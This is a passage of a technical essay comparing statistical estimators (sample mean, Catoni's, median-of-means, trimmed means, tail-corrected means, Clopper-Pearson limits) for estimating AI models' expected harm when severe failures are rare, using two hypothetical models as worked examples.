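The method does badly on the sample with two severe failures. Suppose the evaluator uses twelve values of σ, doubling from 0.24 to 500, and divides δ equally among them. The interval for the smallest σ overlaps all the others, and the final intersection runs from about 0.07 to 0.10. The estimate is therefore about 0.09, as low as when the evaluator supplied the wrong σ. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows an error of about 9.9 here.

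### Lee and Valiant's estimator

*Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ* (Lee and Valiant, 2020) achieves the same leading constant, √2, without knowing σ. Its δ is the total error probability for both sides, so 95% confidence means δ = 0.05. The estimator starts from a median-of-means estimate with log(1/δ) blocks, then removes a fraction of each score's deviation from that estimate. The fraction is proportional to the squared deviation and capped at 1. The fractions add up to (1/3) log(1/δ), which is almost 1 when δ = 0.05.

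In the sample from A, the two severe failures have by far the largest squared deviations, so the estimator discards about half of each and returns 0.55. If the sample contains only one severe failure, the estimator discards nearly all of it and returns 0.05. In effect, it subtracts one severe failure from every sample that has any. It ranks A and B correctly in only about 59% of tests, because one severe failure in A's sample no longer outweighs B's minor harms.

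Lee and Valiant explain the subtraction using the example of yes-or-no events as rare as these. Their count in a sample is skewed, since it can't fall below zero but can rise far above its average. Large overestimates are therefore more likely than equally large underestimates, and lowering the count by (1/3) log(1/δ) evens out the two risks. This adjustment suits someone who wants the smallest symmetric margin at a fixed confidence, but a safety evaluator may not want it, because underestimating harm is usually worse than overestimating it.

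The constant √2 also holds only in the limit as δ and log(1/δ) / n both approach zero. Unlike Catoni's, the theorem gives no explicit margin for 2,000 outputs and a δ of 0.05.

### The best possible error rate

Catoni chose his function because it made the proof work. Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, derive its shape from an optimization problem. They fix an error Δ and search all non-decreasing functions for one whose estimate has the fastest-falling worst-case probability of missing the true mean by more than Δ as the sample size n grows. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one. Its solution is a pair of logarithmic curves like Catoni's, and every non-decreasing function between them achieves the same rate. The optimal curves have two adjustable parameters, one more than Catoni's.

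For distributions with a variance of at most σ², the chance of overestimating the mean by more than Δ is then at most

(1 + Δ² / σ²)^(−n/2)

and the same limit applies to underestimating it. This holds for every n. Van Parys and Zwart also prove that no estimator of any kind can make the worst-case probability fall at a faster exponential rate.

For A and an error of 1, the limit on each side is 37% with 2,000 outputs and falls to 5% with about 6,000. The total risk with 6,000 outputs is therefore at most 10%, while the Chebyshev limit for the sample mean is 17%. Both figures assume that the evaluator knows σ.

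The best function is negligibly better than Catoni's here, because an error of 1 is only a thirtieth of A's standard deviation, and at that ratio the two functions' exponents per output differ by less than 0.1%. The improvement matters when Δ is comparable to σ. At Δ = σ, the exponent is 0.347 for the best function and 0.288 for Catoni's.

The hardest distributions for the optimal estimator take only two values, about one standard deviation on either side of zero, with nearly equal probabilities, which makes them very different from A. A bound that has to cover them can't use the fact that harm scores are never negative and almost always close to zero.

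### Checking results as they arrive

The guarantee for Catoni's interval applies to a sample size fixed in advance, so it doesn't hold if evaluators check the scores during a test and stop once the answer seems clear. Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, simulated heavy-tailed data and checked the interval after every observation, up to 800. The share of runs in which at least one interval had missed the true mean soon exceeded the intended 5%.

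They therefore built a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true mean. After each output, the interval consists of every candidate mean m for which the sum of the ψ values is within a limit that depends on the assumed variance. The evaluator can stop at any time, for any reason, and still use the latest interval. In the simulations, these intervals were only slightly wider than Catoni's.

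A simpler solution is to divide the 5% among all the possible stopping times, but this wastes much of the data. In one example, this method needed 880 observations to show that the mean was above zero, compared with 246 for the confidence sequence.

Wang and Ramdas's method still requires an upper bound on the variance before the test begins. An evaluator who estimates σ from the first few hundred outputs of A would probably see no severe failures among them, and the confidence sequence would soon narrow around 0.05.

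## Trimmed and winsorized means

Trimming and winsorizing are simpler than Catoni's estimator, which compresses extreme scores gradually. To trim, an evaluator drops a fixed share of the most extreme scores and averages the rest. To winsorize, they keep every output but replace the extreme scores with a cutoff value, usually the most extreme remaining score. Either method can apply equally to both ends of the scale (two-sided) or only to the top (one-sided). Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, trace the explicit proposal of both methods to a 1962 paper by Tukey, who wanted to locate the center of data contaminated by outliers.

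The table shows the results of several versions on two samples of 2,000 outputs. The sample from A, also used for Catoni's estimator, has two severe failures and 98 outputs scoring 1. The sample from B has 400 outputs scoring 1 and, like most samples from B, no severe failures.

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1.049 | 0.200 |
| Drop the top 1% | 0.040 | 0.192 |
| Drop the top 1% and the bottom 1% | 0.041 | 0.194 |
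| Winsorize the top 1%, or both ends by 1% | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Drop the top 5% and the bottom 5% | 0 | 0.167 |

Every version except the sample mean ranks B as worse. The bottom end makes almost no difference, because the lowest scores are all 0.

### The split-sample rule

Lugosi and Mendelson analyze a version that chooses its cutoffs from the data. The evaluator

1. splits the outputs at random into two halves of n outputs each,
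2. sorts the first half and finds the two cutoffs that leave a share ε of its scores above the upper one and the same share below the lower one,
3. moves every score in the second half that lies outside the cutoffs to the nearer cutoff, and
4. averages the second half.

The survey calls this a trimmed mean and describes the outside scores as ignored, but its formula clips them, so the method is a form of winsorizing. The share depends on the required confidence:

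ε = 16 log(8/δ) / (3n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate misses the expected harm by no more than

9σ × √(log(8/δ) / n)

For 2,000 outputs and a δ of 0.05, n is 1,000 and ε is 2.7%, so 27 scores in the first half lie above the upper cutoff. About 50 outputs per 1,000 from A score above 0, nearly all of them with a score of 1, so the cutoff is 1. Every score of 1,000 in the second half becomes 1, and the estimate is about 0.05. The allowed error is about 20, or 19 times A's expected harm. Winsorizing the whole sample by a fixed 2.7% also gives 0.05, and trimming it by 2.7% at each end gives 0.02.

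The proof divides the error into the bias from clipping and the random error that remains. Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using both the variance and the range of the data, shows that probably no more than 2ε of the distribution lies above the upper cutoff, and likewise below the lower one. Because the variance is finite, clipping at either cutoff shifts the mean by at most σ√(2ε / (1 − 2ε)). The two shifts are in opposite directions, so the total bias can't exceed the larger one. With 1,000 outputs per half, this bound is about 3.4σ√(log(8/δ) / n).

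The clipped scores have a variance of at most σ² and a limited range, so a second use of Bernstein's inequality bounds the random error of their average by 3σ√(log(2/δ) / n). The two parts of the error add up to less than the stated guarantee. The survey adds the two clipping effects instead of letting them offset each other, and it gives their sum a constant of 6. Its formula for that sum, σ√(32ε), actually gives a constant of 13, which would exceed the guarantee. The tighter argument shows that the guarantee's constant of 9 is still valid here.

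### Severe failures rarer than the trimmed share

Severe failures affect the estimate only if their rate exceeds the share of scores that the evaluator trims or winsorizes at the top. Suppose the evaluator has unlimited outputs from A and drops the top 0.05%. Half of the severe failures remain, and the estimate is 0.55. Winsorizing the same share leaves the mean unchanged, because the highest remaining score is also 1,000. Trimming or winsorizing 0.2% instead eliminates every score of 1,000, and the estimate is about 0.05. More data can't correct this, because the share stays the same.

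The split-sample rule avoids permanent bias because ε shrinks as the test grows. It always places about 27 scores above the upper cutoff, so the cutoff rises to 1,000 only when the first half contains at least 28 severe failures. For A, this becomes more likely than not at about 55,000 total outputs. Near that size, the rule clips either all severe failures to 1 or none of them.

*Semiparametric Exponential Families for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2013) studies the one-sided winsorized mean, which replaces every score above a cap t with t before averaging, for scores with a finite mean but infinite variance. A higher cap reduces the bias but increases the variance. The paper derives that the mean squared error is smallest when t grows in proportion to n^ξ, where n is the number of scores and ξ is the shape parameter of the tail. The share of scores above the cap then falls in proportion to 1/n, so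 the number of clipped scores stays roughly constant as n grows.

### Trimming a handful of scores

Oliveira and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for ordinary two-sided trimming, without splitting the sample. The evaluator drops log(4/δ) scores, rounded up, from each end, which is five when δ = 0.05. In the example sample from A, the top five scores are the two severe failures and three minor harms, so the estimate is 95 / 1,990 ≈ 0.048. About 98% of tests of A contain at most five severe failures, and trimming removes all of them. The guarantee limits the error to about 29.

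Dropping five scores matters less in larger tests. With 20,000 outputs, A produces about 20 severe failures, 15 remain after the five are dropped, and the estimate is about 0.80. With 100,000 outputs, the estimate is about 1.00.

The paper also proves that the constants can come close to the best possible ones if the scores have a finite moment of higher order than the variance. A's scores do, since they cannot exceed 1,000. But the explicit sample-size condition fails for every distribution at 2,000 outputs and a δ of 0.05, and according to the paper, its constants are too large for practical use. Another theorem covers confidence intervals based on the standard deviation of the trimmed scores. In large samples, these intervals are about as narrow as the central limit theorem predicts. For the sample from A, this method gives an interval from 0.038 to 0.057, far below the true value of 1.049.

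Even dropping only the highest score makes the ranking of A and B as unreliable as it is with Lee and Valiant's estimator, which also removes about one severe failure from each sample.

### Corrupted scores and real failures

Trimming is better suited to scores that are wrong. In the standard model of contamination, an adversary inspects the sample and replaces up to a share c of the scores with any values. In an older model by Huber, each score has a probability c of coming from some unknown distribution. In both models, the goal is to estimate the mean of the uncorrupted distribution.

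Oliveira and colleagues show that trimming works if the evaluator drops at least as many scores from each end as the adversary can replace. Any false score that remains then lies between genuine ones, so the estimate stays between two trimmed means of the original sample, one that drops more from the top and one that drops more from the bottom. An evaluator who drops fewer scores has no protection, because a single remaining false score can move the average by any amount. For a δ of 0.05 and up to ten false scores among 2,000, the paper's rule drops 15 from each end. The evaluator has to know in advance a limit on how many scores the adversary can replace.

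More data can't remove all of the error. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, give the best possible error for distributions with finite variance, up to a constant factor, as

σ × (√(log(2/δ) / n) + √c)

The second term doesn't depend on n. They prove that median-of-means achieves this rate if the number of blocks is somewhat more than twice the number of corrupted scores. Earlier work had proved the same rate for the trimmed mean and Catoni's estimator. The known guarantees hold when up to 13% of scores are corrupted for the trimmed mean, 36% for Catoni's estimator and 40% for median-of-means.

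Model A illustrates the √c term. An adversary who can replace about 0.1% of the scores could turn A's severe failures into zeros, or insert equally many false failures into the scores of a model that has none. In either case, the evaluator can't tell from the scores which model produced them, although the models' expected harms differ by about 1.0, which is also the value of σ√c when c is 0.1%.

Real severe failures belong to the distribution whose mean the evaluator wants, so they don't fit the contamination model. If the evaluator treats A's severe failures as contamination, the target becomes the average of the other 99.9% of outputs, which is 0.049. The trimmed estimate of 0.048 is very accurate for that target, but it excludes the harm from A's severe failures.

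Survey statisticians make the same distinction. Ren and Chambers (2002), in *Outlier Robust Imputation of Survey Data via Reverse Calibration*, separate gross errors, such as miscoded values, from "representative" outliers, which are correct values that probably have counterparts outside the sample. Statisticians can fix an error by asking the respondent again, much as an evaluator can have people review severe flags, but asking again only confirms a representative outlier.

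Surveys do winsorize representative outliers to make totals more stable, but one method that Ren and Chambers describe keeps part of the excess. If each sampled unit stands for d units of the population, a value Y above the cutoff K becomes

(Y + (d − 1) × K) / d

The sampled unit counts at its full value for itself, and the other d − 1 units it represents count at the cutoff. This preserves much of the value when the sample covers a large part of the population, but very little in a safety evaluation. If 2,000 outputs stand for a million, d is 500, and with a cutoff of 1, a severe failure scored 1,000 counts as about 3.

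### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean is a two-sided trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest 25% of scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended it for reinforcement learning. Researchers compared agents on dozens of video games but could usually manage only three to ten training runs per game. They reported the mean or median score across games, scaled so that a random player scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

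A few games could dominate the mean, as when two agents scored above 50 on James Bond, while even scores of zero on nearly half of the games did not affect the median. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games and found that estimating the median with adequate precision took roughly 50 to 100 runs per game. The interquartile mean had much narrower intervals and required far fewer runs to detect a given improvement.

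Researchers still use it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) makes it the main measure, on the grounds that outliers inflate the mean, which then overstates an agent's typical performance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also teaches it.

That reasoning doesn't apply to harm. An exceptional score on one game reveals little about an agent's general skill, whereas a severe failure is part of the total harm the evaluator wants to measure. Only 5% of A's outputs and 20% of B's score above 0, so dropping the top 25% gives both an interquartile mean of 0. It would still be 0 if every score above 0 were 1,000. Agarwal and colleagues also recommended plotting the share of runs above each possible score. For harm scores, that plot would show A's higher rate of severe failures.

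Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness, two current evaluation tools, don't list the interquartile mean among their built-in summaries, though both let evaluators add their own functions. Inspect, the framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), provides the mean, its standard error and confidence intervals, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. It offers a median only for combining repeated runs of the same test item, where the default is the mean. Choosing the median can hide severe failures before any averaging across items. If one of five runs scores 1,000 and the others score 0, the median for that item is 0, while the mean is 200. lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* lists both the mean and the median for combining scores across items. The median, like the interquartile mean, is 0 for A and B.

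### Capping losses and adding an allowance

Insurers also limit the influence of large claims, but they add back an estimate of the cost they removed. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for actuaries, describes removing unusually large individual losses and catastrophes from past data and replacing them with a provision based on long-term expectations. Premiums then cover hurricanes without falling after a lucky year or jumping after a hurricane. In property insurance, a common variant is to cap each loss at a fixed amount, then multiply the capped total by a factor that accounts for the excess (*large events*, a set of study notes on setting insurance rates).

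An evaluator can do the same with harm scores:

expected harm = average capped score + rate of severe failures × average excess above the cap

With a cap of 1, A's expected harm is 0.05 + 0.001 × 999 = 1.049, and B's is 0.2001 + 0.0001 × 999 = 0.3. The test measures the first term, the capped mean, precisely because capped scores vary little. Estimating the second term, the allowance for harm above the cap, requires other evidence, such as larger tests or sampling methods that target severe failures.

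Adding the allowance is safer than multiplying by a factor. A's total is 21 times its capped average, while B's is 1.5 times. An evaluator who derived the factor from A and applied it to B would estimate B's expected harm at 4.2 instead of 0.3. A factor is accurate only if severe failures rise and fall with minor harms, and in these two models they don't. Using the same allowance for both models doesn't work either, because B's minor harms would always make it rank as worse.

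Insurers have long records of storms and large claims, but a new AI model may fail in ways that its predecessors did not, so the allowance may be very uncertain. If the evidence only places A's rate of severe failures between 0.05% and 0.2%, its estimated expected harm lies between about 0.55 and 2.05. That range includes the true value and shows readers how much of the estimate depends on the assumed rate.

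## Choosing between the mean and the robust estimators

The table compares the four estimators on tests of 2,000 outputs with δ = 0.05. The typical estimates come from a sample of A with two severe failures and a sample of B with none. Median-of-means uses 24 blocks, Catoni's estimator uses the true σ, and the trimmed mean follows the split-sample rule from Lugosi and Mendelson.

| Estimator | Typical estimate, A | Typical estimate, B | Guaranteed error, A | What the evaluator must know in advance | Effect of a severe failure in A's sample | Tests that rank A as worse |
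|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 1.05 | 0.20 | 3.16 | Nothing | Adds 0.5 | 81% |
| Median-of-means | 0.05 | 0.20 | 6.9 | δ | Almost none, unless half the blocks contain one | Almost none |
| Catoni's estimator | 0.86 | 0.20 | 1.92 | δ, and σ or an upper limit on it | Adds 0.41 | 82% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20 | δ | Counts as 1, unless the half that sets the cutoffs contains at least 28 | Almost none |

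Median-of-means and the trimmed mean almost always rank A as safer, although A's expected harm is three and a half times B's. Both also give very steady results, which would look like confirmation to an evaluator who repeated the test. In 100 repeated tests, median-of-means would put A near 0.05 and B near 0.20 every time. The sample mean ranks the models wrongly in 19% of tests, but repeating the test exposes the problem because its estimates for A jump between 0.05 and 3 or more.

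Every guaranteed error in the table is a multiple of σ, so an evaluator must know σ to compute any of them. Only Catoni's estimator needs σ to compute the estimate itself. According to Van Parys and Zwart, estimators like Catoni's have the best constants when the evaluator knows a bound on the variance, while median-of-means and the trimmed mean adapt to an unknown variance but have larger constants.

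### Why no estimator escapes

Devroye and colleagues proved that every estimator has a minimum error, using two distributions that often produce identical samples. The first gives a score of c with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. The second gives −c instead of c, so the means are pc and −pc.

Suppose n scores are drawn from each distribution, paired so that the rare values fall in the same positions. With probability (1 − p)^n, both samples consist entirely of zeros. An estimator then returns the same number for both, and that number is at least pc away from one of the two means. So for at least one of the distributions, the error is pc or more with probability at least (1 − p)^n / 2.

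In the version of the proof by Lugosi and Mendelson, the rare value has the probability

p = log(2/δ) / (2n)

which keeps the chance of two all-zero samples at 2δ or more. For 2,000 outputs and a δ of 0.05, p is about 0.0009, almost the same as the rate of A's severe failures. Both samples are all zeros 15.8% of the time, so one of the distributions produces an error of at least pc in 7.9% of tests or more. If the distributions have the same variance as A, pc is 0.96. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error than that at 95% confidence for every distribution with this variance. (Lugosi and Mendelson state a limit of σ√(log(1/δ) / n), or 1.22, which is more than this p yields. It still holds here, because normally distributed data alone force an error of 1.39.)

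A similar pair can occur in a safety evaluation, although the exact mirror image can't because harm scores can't be negative. Model A and a copy of it whose severe failures score 0 instead of 1,000 have expected harms of 1.049 and 0.049. In 13.5% of tests, A's sample contains no severe failure, so the scores don't distinguish the two models. Any estimate then misses one of the expected harms by at least 0.5, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.5 for both models at 95% confidence.

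This limit comes entirely from samples without severe failures. When a sample contains any, its scores distinguish A from its harmless copy, but median-of-means and trimming discard that information.

Dang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality in Mean Estimation*, extended the two-point idea to every distribution with a finite mean. Each has a partner with a different mean that n observations can't reliably tell apart from it, even though no value is more than twice as likely under the partner. The distance between the means is at least 1/32 of the sum of two parts:

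- the change in the mean when one trims a share 0.45 × log(1/δ) / n of the distribution, starting with the values farthest from the mean
- the standard deviation of what remains, times √(4.5 × log(1/δ) / n)

With 2,000 outputs and a δ of 0.05, the trimmed share is 0.067%. That covers all of B's severe failures and two-thirds of A's, so the first part is 0.10 for B and 0.67 for A. The theorem applies only when δ and log(1/δ) / n are small enough, and its factor of 1/32 makes it too weak to give a useful margin at this sample size. It still shows that harm in a sufficiently rare tail is part of the unavoidable error.

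This limit remains even if higher moments exist. Assuming symmetry around the mean can remove it, but harm scores are far from symmetric. Dang and colleagues also prove that median-of-means achieves the best possible error up to a constant factor, but they note that statisticians don't recommend it in practice because its variance in large samples is high.

### One estimate for several confidence levels

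An evaluator might want a single estimate with a tight error bound at both 95% and 99.9% confidence. Without further assumptions, no single estimator has a sub-Gaussian error bound at widely different confidence levels.

Lugosi and Mendelson prove this with random counts. In one case the n counts add up to 1 on average, and in the other to a larger number c. When the total is exactly c, the samples have the same distribution in both cases. An estimator that is accurate in the second case at moderate confidence must often return a value near c / n for such samples. It then does the same in the first case, where that value is far too high, more often than a guarantee at very high confidence allows. The proof uses extreme confidence levels, with one δ of about 1 in 1,900 and the other too small to matter in practice, but Lugosi and Mendelson chose them for simplicity.

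Devroye and colleagues show that one estimator can work for many confidence levels if the evaluator knows the variance up to a constant factor. The constant in their error bound grows in proportion to the ratio of the highest possible σ to the lowest. For A, an evaluator might consider any σ from 0.216, the value in a sample without severe failures, to the maximum of 500. The ratio is then about 2,300, which makes the bound useless.

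No sub-Gaussian guarantee holds across confidence levels, even for yes-or-no outcomes such as whether an output is a severe failure. The sample mean satisfies a weaker bound at every level, with the range of the scores in place of σ. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the error is at most 1,000 × √(log(2/δ) / (2n)), which is 30.4 for 2,000 outputs at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05).

### Underestimates and overestimates

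A guarantee of the form "within 1.92 of the expected harm" treats overestimates and underestimates alike. In a safety evaluation, an overestimate may lead to more testing or a delayed release, while an underestimate may lead a developer to release a model that causes severe harm.

The next table separates the two kinds of error for A. Each figure is an average over all possible tests, and a test counts as zero when its error is in the other direction.

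| Estimator | Average underestimate | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Catoni's estimator, true σ | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Median-of-means, 24 blocks | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If underestimates and overestimates are penalized equally, Catoni's estimator has the lowest average loss, at 0.51 against 0.54 for the sample mean. The sample mean becomes the better choice once an underestimate is penalized about one and a half times as heavily as an equally large overestimate. At a ratio of ten to one, the average losses are 3.0 for the sample mean, 3.6 for Catoni's estimator and 10.0 for median-of-means.

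An evaluator who only needs an upper limit can assign the whole 5% error probability to underestimates, because Catoni's proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately. The margin above the estimate then falls from 1.92 to 1.73. A one-sided margin would also be valid for median-of-means and the trimmed mean, but their estimates would still leave out the severe failures.

### The debate in finance

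Banks and insurers face a similar choice when they calculate how much capital to hold against losses. Their two most common measures are value-at-risk, a high quantile of the losses, and CVaR.

Dell'Aquila and Embrechts (2006), in *Extremes and robustness*, defend robust methods even for the study of extreme losses. They argue that a robust method reduces the weight of an observation because it doesn't fit the pattern of the majority, not because it is large. In one simulation, they drew 95% of 300 observations from a skewed distribution and 5% from a cluster of unusually low values. The robust fit reduced the weight of the low cluster but did not reduce the weight of the highest values. In another, a robust fit was more accurate than the standard one even when less than 1% of the data was contaminated.

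As a real example, they fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 109 Danish fire insurance losses above 10 million kroner from 1980 to 1990. The standard fit gave a tail shape ξ of 0.50, and the robust fit gave 0.37 because it put much less weight on some of the largest fires. The difference is about one standard error, but it matters for the price of insurance. Under the robust fit, the average loss above the threshold is 17% smaller, and losses that exceed the threshold by more than 100 million kroner are half as common.

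Dell'Aquila and Embrechts treat the gap as a warning that a few fires determine the result, but they don't conclude that the insurer should use the lower figure. They leave the analyst to decide whether to keep those fires, discount them or change the model. They write that an analyst may legitimately want to fit the largest losses well, but should say so explicitly. They also warn against applying robust methods blindly.

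Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) make a stronger case for robustness in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*. They examined 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives, with a 99% value-at-risk of $8.9 million and a CVaR of $9.3 million for the worst 1%. Adding a single loss of $20 million raises the CVaR by about 12%, and a larger loss would raise it further, without limit. The value-at-risk hardly changes, however large the added loss.

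Cont and colleagues also prove that avoiding this sensitivity means giving up coherence, another property that regulators want. A coherent risk measure has to satisfy four conditions, one of which is subadditivity: the risk of two portfolios together can't exceed the sum of their separate risks. They study measures that are weighted averages of quantiles. Such a measure is subadditive only if the weights never decrease toward the worst losses, and its estimate from past data is robust only if the most extreme losses have zero weight. Together, these conditions would make every weight zero, so no measure of this type can be both coherent and robust. The same reasoning applies to expected harm, which gives every quantile equal weight.

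Given this conflict, Cont and colleagues prefer robustness because an unstable estimate is "of little use in practice". They cite work showing that value-at-risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and that combining very heavy-tailed risks can increase the danger. As a compromise, they propose averaging the quantiles between two limits, which leaves out the worst losses. For models A and B, an evaluator could average the worst 5% of outputs after excluding the worst 0.1%. Both models then score exactly 1, although their CVaRs are 20.98 and 3.00.

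Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, reply that this comparison ignores incentives. (Embrechts also co-wrote the earlier defense of robust methods.) Cont and colleagues applied both measures to the same portfolio, but once a regulator has chosen a measure, firms select portfolios that score well on it, so value-at-risk and CVaR will be applied to different portfolios. Embrechts and colleagues worked out the best portfolios for several simple problems and examined what happens if the firm's model of the market is slightly wrong. Portfolios optimized for value-at-risk were generally fragile, while those optimized for CVaR generally were not. Fragile here means that a small error in the model could make the actual risk much higher than the calculated risk.

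The reply about incentives applies at least as strongly to AI developers. Suppose a developer halves A's rate of minor harms but doubles its rate of severe failures to 0.2%. Expected harm rises from 1.05 to 2.02, but the median-of-means estimate falls from about 0.05 to 0.02. A developer who used that estimate to choose between the two versions would select the more dangerous one.

The defenders' first argument is also weaker for harm scores. In the Danish data, losses of many sizes connect ordinary fires to the largest ones, so a large loss can fit the pattern. A's scores jump from 1 to 1,000, so no pattern in the other 99.9% of outputs could show that a score of 1,000 is genuine. The defenders' proposal to use robust methods as a diagnostic applies much better to harm scores. If the sample mean is 1.05 and median-of-means gives 0.05, a few outputs must account for nearly all the measured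 harm, and the evaluator should read them. A small gap between the estimates is less informative, because both are about 0.05 when A's sample contains no severe failure.

### When each estimator is right

The sample mean is the right choice when the evaluator wants an unbiased estimate of expected harm and has enough data. A standard error of 10% of the expected harm requires about 91,000 outputs from A or 111,000 from B. An unbiased estimate is also useful in smaller tests if evaluators later combine their results. The average of ten sample means from separate tests of A is centered on the true value with a standard error of 0.22, while the average of ten median-of-means estimates is still about 0.05.

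Median-of-means and the trimmed mean suit scores that may be wrong and that nobody can check, such as ratings from anonymous users, provided the evaluator can limit the share of false scores. They also describe typical behavior well, for example when a developer wants to know whether an update has made minor harms more common. The report should then label the result as typical harm so that readers don't mistake it for expected harm.

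Catoni's estimator is worth using when outside evidence limits the variance. If that evidence puts A's variance at 5,000 or less, the estimator's error is guaranteed to be at most 4.3 at 95% confidence, compared with 7.1 for the sample mean under Chebyshev's bound. At 99.9% confidence, the limits are 6.2 for Catoni's estimator and 50 for the sample mean.

### The split estimate

For most safety evaluations, it is better to estimate ordinary harm and severe harm separately and add them:

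expected harm = (sum of ordinary scores) / n + rate of severe failures × average severity

The ordinary scores are those at or below the severe-failure threshold. In the sample from A with two severe failures, 98 outputs score 1, the observed rate is 2 / 2,000 and the severity is 1,000:

98 / 2,000 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 0.049 + 1 = 1.049

This equals the sample mean, as it always does when the rate and severity come from the same sample as the ordinary scores. Splitting the formula helps only because it lets the evaluator use better evidence for the second term, which contributes nearly all of the uncertainty. The first term has a standard error of only about 0.005 and needs no robust estimator, because the threshold already limits how high an ordinary score can be.

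Suppose the evaluator scores 2,000 outputs from A in full and checks another 18,000 only for severe failures. The standard error of the split estimate is then about 0.22 instead of 0.71. If they do the same for B, they rank the two models correctly in over 99% of tests.

Insurers use a similar method when they cap losses and add an allowance, except that their capped average still includes part of each severe loss. In both methods, the added term is only as reliable as the evidence for it. A sample with no severe failures gives an observed rate of zero, but the true rate may still be above zero. The severity is also uncertain when some severe failures are much worse than others, and if the estimate is off by a factor of two, the added term is too.

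### Peng's tail-corrected mean

The split estimate needs an average severity, which a handful of failures may not provide. Peng (2001), in *Estimating the mean of a heavy tailed distribution*, proposed an estimator that infers it from the shape of the tail. Brahimi, Meraghni and colleagues (2012), in *A Bias-reduced Estimator for the Mean of a Heavy-tailed Distribution*, give the formula for scores that are never negative. The analyst sets aside the k highest scores and uses the next-highest score, u, as a threshold. The estimate is

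(k / n) × u / (1 − ξ) + (sum of the other n − k scores) / n

Here k / n is the rate of high scores and u / (1 − ξ) is their average severity. The severity formula assumes a Pareto tail with shape ξ below 1. Hill's estimator gives an estimate of ξ by averaging log(X / u) over the k highest scores X.

Unlike an average of the observed severe scores, this formula allows for outputs worse than any in the sample. Peng designed it for a ξ between 0.5 and 1, where the variance is infinite but the mean is not. A's severe failures all score exactly 1,000, so they don't follow a Pareto distribution, and the formula fails on the sample with two severe failures:

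| High scores set aside, k | Estimated ξ | Estimated expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | above 1 | None |
| 14 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

Moving a single score from one group to the other changes the estimate by a factor of four. Brahimi and colleagues call the choice of k a thorny issue even for data that suit the method, because Hill's estimator varies widely when k is small and is biased when k is large.

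They tested Peng's estimator on simulated data with a ξ of 0.67 and a true mean of 2.68. With 2,000 observations, its estimates averaged 3.12, which is 16% too high. Their version, which corrects part of the bias, averaged 2.91. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean only about 80% of the time with 1,000 observations. These figures are a rough guide, because several of the root-mean-square errors in the same results are smaller than the corresponding biases, which is impossible.

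Later methods also combine observed scores below a threshold with a fitted tail above it. *Semiparametric Exponential Families for Heavy-Tailed Data* proves that its estimator converges faster than winsorizing when the variance is infinite. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail and measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling from the fitted model. An evaluator with hundreds of severe failures that vary widely in severity could use such a fit to estimate the severity term. With only two failures, it is safer to take the severity from the rubric or records of comparable incidents and to state the range of plausible values.

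## Confidence limits when severe failures are few or absent

A sample of 2,000 outputs with two severe failures gives a split estimate of 1.049 for model A, but the same sample could plausibly come from a model whose severe failure rate is three times A's or a third of A's. An evaluator can calculate how far the true rate may be from the observed rate, because each output either is a severe failure or isn't. The calculation assumes that people have confirmed the severe flags and that the outputs are independent.

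### The rule of three and the exact interval

If the true rate of severe failures is p, a test of n outputs contains none with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, and log 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is about 3 / n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalized in 1983, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). With 2,000 outputs and no severe failure, the limit is 0.15%, so the test can't rule out A's true rate of 0.1%.

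The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the idea to any number of failures K. Its upper limit is the rate at which K or fewer failures would occur in only 2.5% of tests, and its lower limit is the rate at which K or more would. For two failures, the upper limit solves

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) + (n(n − 1) / 2) × p² × (1 − p)^(n − 2) = 0.025

If 2,000 outputs contain two severe failures, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.012% to 0.36%, so the highest compatible rate is 30 times the lowest. If they contain none, the interval runs from 0 to 0.18%. This upper limit is higher than the one-sided 95% limit of 0.15% because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% error on each side.

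The upper limit falls slightly with each harmless output and jumps with each severe failure. If the first severe failure is output 2,001, the limit rises from 0.18% to 0.28%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the method for these jumps and for its lower limit of zero when a sample contains no harmful output. That lower limit is unavoidable, because a model that never fails would produce the same sample.

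### From the rate to expected harm

The evaluator needs separate limits on the ordinary and severe parts of the split estimate. The probability that either limit fails is at most the sum of their error probabilities, so the evaluator divides δ between them. The severe part should get most of δ because it is far more uncertain.

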